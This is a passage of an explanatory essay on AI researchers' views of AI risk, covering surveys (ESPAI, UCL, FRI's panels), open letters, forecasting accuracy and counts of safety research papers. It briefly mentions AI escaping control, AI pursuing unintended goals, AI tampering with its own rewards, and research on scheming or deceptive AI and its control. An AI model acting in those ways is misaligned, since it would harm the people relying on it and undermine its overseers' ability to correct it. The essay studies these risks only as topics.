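ESPAI respondents also worried about the everyday harms that topped the UCL list. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 of them eleven possible developments and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

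| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI helps people spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

In ESPAI, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven scenarios by how much extreme concern it attracted. The two surveys therefore rank researchers' worries in a fairly similar order, with misinformation far above an AI system that escapes control. But ESPAI respondents, unlike UCL's, could mark as many scenarios as they liked, and every scenario drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from more than 30% of them.

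### Support for safety research

The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. That year, 34% chose "much more", the strongest answer available, and 8% wanted it prioritized less.

The timing of the rise suggests that famous people's warnings were not driving researchers' answers. Nearly all of the rise had happened by August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the widely publicised open letters of 2023. Warnings were widespread in 2023, but the extinction medians did not move between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

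The 70% figure does not measure support for research on extinction specifically, because the question defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. Its examples included studying long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier to understand and, for half of the 2023 respondents, finding and reducing bias. A researcher who cared only about unfair hiring software could have answered "much more".

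Most respondents also did not want AI progress to slow down. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

### Signed statements

Since 2023, many researchers have also signed public warnings. That year the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to make modern AI possible and who had just left Google, also signed.

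A second statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A day later the total had passed 1,200, according to Fortune (2026), and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave it as 1,324.

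These statements show that people at the centre of AI development, not only outsiders, are willing to warn publicly of the danger. In 2015, the warnings seemed to come mostly from outsiders. But the statements can't show what share of researchers agree.

A survey team chooses whom to ask and counts every answer, including disagreement, whereas a petition collects only agreement. People who don't sign may think the risk is imaginary, dislike the wording, fear trouble at work or never have seen the text. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi, 2026) includes figures from the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Signatures equalled 9.8% of the employee count for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind division, or about 4% of the three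 workforces together. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, since many of them may not have known about the letter. The employee counts include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers.

The list of signers also reflects how the organisers gathered names and what employers thought. About half of the signatures in Trask's count came from Anthropic, though it had only about a fifth of the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing is easier when an employer approves, but some people were still cautious. A copy of the list that a GitHub user made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones.

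People can also sign the same text for different reasons. The signers asked for the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, which is much easier to support than what Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported, that they had "begged" the government to slow it down. The Decoder concluded from the comments on the statement's website that the signers did not all agree. Shengjia Zhao of Meta warned of unprecedented risks to society and safety, while Kim Stachenfeld of Google said more mildly that people should understand the consequences of technology used on such a scale. Neither comment mentions extinction, and signing did not require believing in a 5% chance of it.

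### Two surveys from 2026

Surveys since then have produced some higher numbers, but from less representative groups. In June 2026 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland published the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts considered 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They were specialists in assessing AI risk, and some came from government and civil society. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction, since $100 billion in losses was enough. The survey is useful evidence about the risks, but not about what ordinary AI researchers think.

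The Cybernews poll of October 2026 came closer to sampling ordinary researchers. Of its 103 respondents, 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In ESPAI's 2023 round, a similar share, 41%, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, though "catastrophe" may cover milder disasters. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, its figure could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

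Cybernews also asked for the biggest AI risk of the next ten years. Misuse by people came first with 37.9%, followed by structural effects, such as the concentration of power, with 28.2%. AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend came third, with 20.4%, according to Playtech. In the UCL survey, only 4% named alignment and control. Opinions may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, and UCL's question was also open-ended, while people choose an answer more readily when it is listed.

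## The view that AI researchers cannot forecast the risk

A third view holds that researchers' opinions are weak evidence about AI's dangers, whether the researchers are calm or alarmed. The first two views treat researchers as good judges of those dangers and disagree about what they think. But designing a better engine doesn't teach an engineer how cars will change cities, and someone who is good at training AI models may be no better than other people at predicting how the models will affect society.

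### Poor records and claims that nobody can test

The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written on the history of ideas about human extinction, bases this view on experts' poor record of prediction. Grace and colleagues accept much of this argument. They acknowledge that experts in other fields have forecast badly and that, as far as they know, the people they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting. Respondents also gave very different answers to the same questions, so only some of those answers can be close to the truth.

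Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a different objection, which is that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. She was speaking in a CNN report, carried by Scripps News, on predictions such as that of Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

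Hubinger's estimate has this problem. If humanity survives to 2036, that won't prove him wrong, because he thought survival was possible and may well have thought it likely. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the estimate. As Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' forecasts by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. That method doesn't work well for a forecast that all humans will die.

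Critics can still test parts of the story. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that AI could easily produce a deadly virus, because making one requires a delicate sequence of physical steps. But Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks these details don't matter, because an AI that could improve itself would find methods people can't imagine. He may be right, but his answer removes the parts of the argument that anyone could check. Xing told CNN that such handwaving is fine in a debate but can't support legislation.

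In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that a bad probability estimate may be worse than none. Most probabilities people encounter come from a grounded method, so people trust a number more than a vague worry, even when the number is a guess. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor write, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, which an unexplained probability can't provide. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and considers its work extremely valuable.

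Katja Grace replies that policy rests on guesses anyway, since a government that ignores extinction risk is guessing that the risk is tiny. In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues call educated guesses unreliable but unavoidable, and consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make them. Even rough guesses can refute confident claims of safety. Grace and colleagues argue that experts' answers would not be so spread out if they shared strong evidence that a catastrophe was implausible. This is a good reply to anyone who says that experts know AI to be safe. It is much weaker support for a risk of 5% rather than 0.5%, because experts without strong evidence could give a wide range of answers in either case.

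*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggests how governments could use forecasts without trusting the exact numbers. It compares the problem to military planning, where officials prepare for serious and plausible events without first agreeing how likely they are. This approach seems reasonable for cheap precautions, such as monitoring how much AI research is done by AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is much harder to dismiss when governments are considering costly restrictions.

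### From three answers to a date

Nobody can measure the accuracy of an extinction forecast, but ESPAI respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do specific tasks, and some of those predictions can now be checked against what has happened.

For each milestone, half of the respondents said how many years it would take before the milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

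Since three points leave gaps, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or compresses it in time. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers to fit three points, so it usually passes near a person's answers without matching them all exactly. When someone wrote "never", the team entered 100 million years.

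The team then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The forecast date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher sees a 50% chance within 10 years and another sees a 50% chance within 100 years, and both have the simplest gamma curve (k = 1). After 26 years, the first curve has reached about 84% and the second about 16%, so the average is 50%. The combined forecast is therefore 26 years, although neither researcher gave an answer close to that and the midpoint of their answers is 55.

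A 50% date of 2047 means that the probabilities researchers give for reaching the milestone by 2047 average 50%. Individual researchers may disagree enormously, so it doesn't mean that half of them expect the milestone by then.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average of 1,714 answers reached a 50% probability in 2047. They also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the average of 774 answers reached 50% only in 2116. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. The gap between the two dates was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

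Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for all occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Some may also have imagined employers using the machines, though the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the 2116 estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

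The form of the answer also had a large effect. On the question about tasks, people who gave years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the team gave both forms equal weight.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for all tasks also moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. An estimate that moves 48 years in fourteen months was imprecise to begin with, even though real advances can justify a large revision.

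All this is strong evidence that researchers can't predict when very general and distant events will happen. It is weaker evidence that they can't answer narrower questions, because someone with confused ideas about "all occupations" may still have a good sense of when software will be able to do a particular job.

### The 2023 forecasts and what happened

Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrower tasks. Respondents expected six of them to take more than ten years, and these four had the longest waits:

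| Task | Years until a 50% chance, counted from 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | Done in September 2026 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | Done by September 2026 at the latest |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 | No clear success |
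| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | Not demonstrated |

Researchers had forecast that AI would not have an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, until about 2050. AI solved two within little more than three years of that forecast. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

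A single early success can't refute a 50% date, since the forecast included some chance of success before then. Two successes within three months are harder to explain by luck. But the two forecasting errors are not fully independent, because AI that becomes very good at mathematics will probably solve several hard problems at around the same time.

A critic could also easily mislead people by citing only the failures. Harford describes a similar kind of selection by Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who did well by advertising his more successful predictions. The bottom half of the table looks better for the researchers. In the first tests by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and nobody has shown a robot wiring a new home. These forecasts are for 2042 and 2040, so they may still turn out to be about right.

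Respondents also gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to code an entire payment site from scratch by 2028. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that forecast was probably sound or slightly too cautious. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11, so progress didn't beat expectations everywhere.

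The clearest cases of predictions that set too early a date are from well-known individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions and counts four of the five settled ones as misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, so Amodei's prediction came true late and at one company.

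The site is small and selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate can't be applied to researchers in general. But Hinton's mistake shows that a leading expert can badly overestimate how quickly AI will replace people in a profession. Respondents to the large survey underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics, where a proof can be completed without hospitals or employers changing how they work.

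### Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

If AI researchers are poor forecasters, one could ask good forecasters instead. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. In 2022 FRI brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

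The specialists were much more worried. According to Longterm Wiki, they saw a 20% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 9% for the superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%.

FRI found a far larger gap in a later project with 22 people. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. These estimates show how far apart informed people can be, but not how far specialists and superforecasters differ in general, because FRI chose the participants for their disagreement about AI.

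It is tempting to side with the people who have the better record. However, 38 of the tournament's questions now have answers, and on AI the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
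|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. These four outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated errors would be. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

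The two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Typical individuals in either group did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or numbers that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a survey to any one expert's opinion.

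FRI also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their views about long-term risk were all close to zero. So there is little reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates because of their record, or the specialists' high ones because of their better results on AI. But FRI used only 38 questions, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

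### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI began collecting regular forecasts from a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and it plans to continue through 2028. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, so the panel can't be treated as a survey of AI researchers, although FRI found that the four expert groups gave similar forecasts.

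LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 of the panel's experts and 58 of its superforecasters in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave at least 81%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate that across the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. LEAP's experts had seen two more years of progress than ESPAI's, and their question also counted AI that only assisted, which may partly explain why their forecast looks more optimistic than ESPAI's 27-year wait.

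AI nearly reached one of the panel's short-range forecasts within weeks. In spring 2026 FRI asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3 hours and 24 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left.

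Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The first two rows below come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, and the other two from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
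|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate of 5% by 2100 equals ESPAI's 2023 median, but the two questions differ. The panel's question covers a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and from which the rest recover, while ESPAI's covers a permanent loss of human power, even if nobody dies.

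The superforecasters' estimate is about half the experts', a small gap compared with those in FRI's earlier projects. But the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

Forecasts of smaller disasters partly answer Khlaaf's objection, because people will be around to check them. Harford suggests that we might also learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a public dashboard where FRI now has AI models forecast disasters of several sizes. According to Harford, the forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. It is unknown whether a good record on small disasters carries over to enormous ones, and the tournament results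 are not encouraging.

One of the panel's best-known numbers was wrong as first published. FRI had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cancer cures. Readers who commented on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that FRI had instead asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the closest of three descriptions.

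The share of votes an expert predicts for an outcome can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. FRI accepted this criticism and corrected its wording. The design was sensible because FRI can count votes in 2030 and score the predictions, but we can't tell from the answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The 23% is therefore not a suitable weight for the "slow" and "rapid" rows in the table above.

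### What missed dates imply about the risk

Since researchers expected AI's mathematical successes far too late, it may seem that they must have underestimated the danger as well. To see why this doesn't follow, split the risk into two parts, leaving aside catastrophes caused by less advanced systems:

chance of catastrophe by a date = chance of advanced AI by that date × chance that it causes a catastrophe by then, if it arrives

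Suppose a researcher puts the first part at 40% and the second at 10%, which makes the risk 4%. If progress is faster than expected and the first part should have been 80%, correcting that alone raises the risk to 8%. But if the second part should also have been 2%, the risk is 1.6%, and the original estimate was too high. The Navier–Stokes solution is evidence about the first part, but it is very little evidence about the second, which depends on how such systems behave and whether people can control them.

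Several of ESPAI's risk estimates hardly depend on dates. The main extinction question had no deadline, and people answering the question about long-run effects were told to assume that machines able to do every task would exist at some point. A researcher who expects these machines in 2030 and one who expects them in 2100 can give the same answer. According to Grace and colleagues, the expected date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

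The panel's answers provide the best argument that the estimates are too low. The experts' median estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and both optimists and pessimists told FRI that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. An expert who accepts this and sees AI advance faster than expected should raise their estimate. But the size of the change, and even its direction, depends on the experts' beliefs about what rapid progress would lead to, which no event has tested yet.

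## What AI researchers work on

Few AI researchers spend much of their time on forecasts or on general intelligence. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, tried to explain why in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shortly after Nick Bostrom spoke about superintelligence at a large AI conference in Phoenix, Arizona. Conitzer describes researchers complaining on social media that the invitation had given Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Conitzer assumed that most of the others had shrugged and gone back to work, and he asked whether they simply didn't care about the future of humanity.

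### Why researchers turned to narrower problems

Conitzer's account starts in the 1950s, when early programs did things few people had expected of computers. Researchers made grand promises, but methods that worked on small, artificial examples failed on larger, messier real problems. The field's reputation suffered and funders cut support. Researchers call such a slump an "AI winter", and another followed later. Many people in machine learning stopped describing their work as AI. Most of those who kept the name also moved to narrower problems, such as automatic planning, which has helped astronomers schedule the Hubble Space Telescope's observations.

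Researchers worked on narrow problems partly for the sake of their reputations, but also because these problems seemed to be real obstacles on the way to more general AI, and solving them often did some immediate good. Conitzer's list of what motivates his colleagues starts with reducing deaths in car accidents. Researchers had also learned not to infer too much from one success. Beating a chess champion once looked like a good test of progress towards AI, but the programs that did it used special techniques that were little help with anything else.

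Researchers had come to distrust anything that sounded like hype. In the panel discussion after Bostrom's talk, Oren Etzioni drew laughs by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted that the lack of data was inherent in the problem.

Conitzer gives one insider's interpretation, without figures, but he does more than defend his colleagues. He also says that the people who know most about AI can't be complacent, and that most of them dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, until a few stubborn researchers got impressive results with it. That history shows that the field can badly misjudge which ideas deserve attention.

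Nine years later, Conitzer returned to the subject with Stuart Russell in a chapter of AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research. They wrote that AI researchers' reluctance to speculate had left the far future to philosophers such as Bostrom, and that some ideas that once seemed futuristic had become ordinary. Even five years earlier, they thought, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system by telling it in English to answer like a peaceful and wise person. By then, a good number of leading academics had signed public warnings. Researchers had become more willing to talk about the future, but most still worked on limited technical problems.

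### How a car finds a pedestrian

Driver assistance is one of those problems. To brake for a pedestrian, a car has to find one in the pictures from its camera, which reach the computer as grids of numbers. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable settings, turns each grid into a list of boxes that mark where a pedestrian might be, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train the network on pictures in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. When the network's boxes differ from these, the training procedure slightly adjusts the settings to reduce the difference.

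Researchers compare detectors on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled pictures with a scoring rule. A well-known one from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses about ten hours of video from a car driving through city traffic. Its rule first has to settle when a box is close enough to the true one:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

An overlap above 0.5 counts as a hit. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6, which is a hit. If the network's box were 20 pixels off, the overlap would be 0.33, and the result would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

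Someone also has to decide how confident the network must be before a box counts. With a low threshold, the detector misses few people but reports many who aren't there. The Caltech rule therefore takes the share of pedestrians missed at nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per hundred pictures to one per picture, and combines them:

score = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₉)^(1/9)

Here m₁ to m₉ are the nine shares, and a lower score is better. A typical paper might propose a better way to recognise people half hidden behind parked cars and report that the score fell from 10% to 9%.

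Such a gain can take years to reach a car, and many never do. Engineers at a carmaker or one of its suppliers have to make the method fast enough for the car's small computer, retrain it on their own recordings and combine its output with radar. They replay many hours of driving to check that the car won't brake for shadows or posters, then test it on a track with dummies. A detector with an excellent score can still disappoint them, because the benchmark gives every missed box the same weight. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so missing somebody in one picture hardly matters, but missing them for a whole second could be fatal.

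Small improvements can still save lives. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in a fifth of a second. If it slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is realistic on a dry road, it needs about 12 metres to stop. If one car detects a pedestrian just in time to stop, another that detects the same person a fifth of a second later will hit them at about 24 km/h.

### Papers by topic

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the newest large count of papers by topic. The institute took English-language publications from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and used software to label their topics from information such as titles and abstracts. It counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013.

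| Topic label | Publications in 2024 | Share of all AI publications |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 76% |
| Computer vision | 118,490 | 46% |
| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 23% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 21% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 13% |
| Knowledge-based systems | 20,590 | 8% |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a publication can have several labels. A paper on detecting pedestrians would probably get the first three. Dividing the number of vision publications by the number of AI publications gives computer vision a share of 46%. Stanford HAI gives 22.4%, but that figure matches vision's share of all the labels in the chart, so 46% is the better measure of how many papers involve vision.

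This count has no separate category for driver assistance. The nearest is computer vision, which also includes software for finding tumours in scans and sorting photographs, so these figures don't show how many researchers work on cars. Only 2% of publications are labelled as robotics, yet the two largest robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, drew about 15,000 of the 101,000 people who attended the 16 AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks. Some of the work presented there probably carries other labels.

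It is even harder to say how much research aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the software labels papers by subject and method, not by goal. Even the label that seems closest, generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images or code, can include work by people with no interest in AGI, such as a hospital team that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes. A paper labelled only as machine learning may also turn out to be an important step towards AGI.

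The reasons that researchers give in their papers are more informative, though the best-known study of them is now dated. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The papers more often stressed performance, efficiency and novelty. Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophes, had made much the same complaint. He wrote that work on recognising images and speech could benefit society but really focused on making AI more capable.

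These papers came from two selective conferences, so they can't represent the whole field. But they suggest that when influential researchers left long-term risk out of a paper, they often left out every other social consequence too.

### How many papers are about safety

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 45,000 articles on AI safety, security and related concerns from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The number per year roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too. ETO used a deliberately broad definition of safety and trained a model to pick out the articles from a very large academic collection. It counted only articles with English titles and abstracts, and it warns that the model sometimes picks out articles that don't belong.

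A later update, ETO's *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024. These made up 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 worldwide. Robert Bosch, a German firm that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, was among the ten companies with the most articles. It had 93, more than the chipmaker Nvidia. ETO doesn't say what Bosch's articles were about, but many may well have been about cars. Conitzer and Russell also treat keeping a self-driving car from running people over as a safety issue, and by that standard, work on improving pedestrian detection counts as AI safety research.

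A newer count found a larger share despite using a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The safety group covered work on the most advanced AI systems and on AI that doesn't do what people intend, while papers on fairness, truthfulness and reliability went into separate groups. The safety group grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

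The two counts differ mainly in what they compare safety papers with. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO must have counted more than two million AI articles in six years, many of them about applications. The three conferences are far more selective and attract people who develop machine learning methods, as many safety researchers do. The conference count is also more recent and shows a sharp rise between 2023 and 2024, just after ETO's period ends.

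Even the conference count includes a lot of ordinary technical work. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, with 657 papers. Only 98 papers, fewer than two in every thousand accepted, are about scheming or deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways to control AI that people can't trust. But somebody who fears a catastrophe may well study interpretability, and much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts.

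Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked more closely at what safety papers are about. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and added papers traced from 11 influential ones. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 (14%) after checking the abstracts and then the full texts. They excluded papers that did not give safe AI as a motive and papers that were useful only for one application. Most work on driver assistance would probably have failed the second test, even though ETO's definition allows it.

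Of the eight kinds of risk in the 383 papers, the most common was noisy or unusual data, such as pictures with the wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included AI that tampers with its own rewards. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in this group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction will put off researchers who work on practical dangers and make people who doubt forecasts of extinction resist safety measures in general.

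Their description fits the papers well, although they left out most preprints and all online forums, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. It also implies that very few safety papers may deal with catastrophic risk, so a large number of them is weak grounds for reassuring the public. An even broader definition could make safety research look enormous. In the AAAI report, Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia calls making AI factual and trustworthy the largest single topic of AI research today, but the conference count doesn't include papers on truthfulness in safety.

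### What researchers say should have priority

The AAAI report also includes a survey of 475 people from the association's community. Two thirds gave an academic institution as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. More than half of all respondents were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents said they would prioritise designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The other 23% put AGI first, which is probably the closest thing to a measure of how many researchers favour direct pursuit. However, these figures show what researchers prefer rather than what they work on, and an "acceptable" balance of risks and benefits is easy to support.

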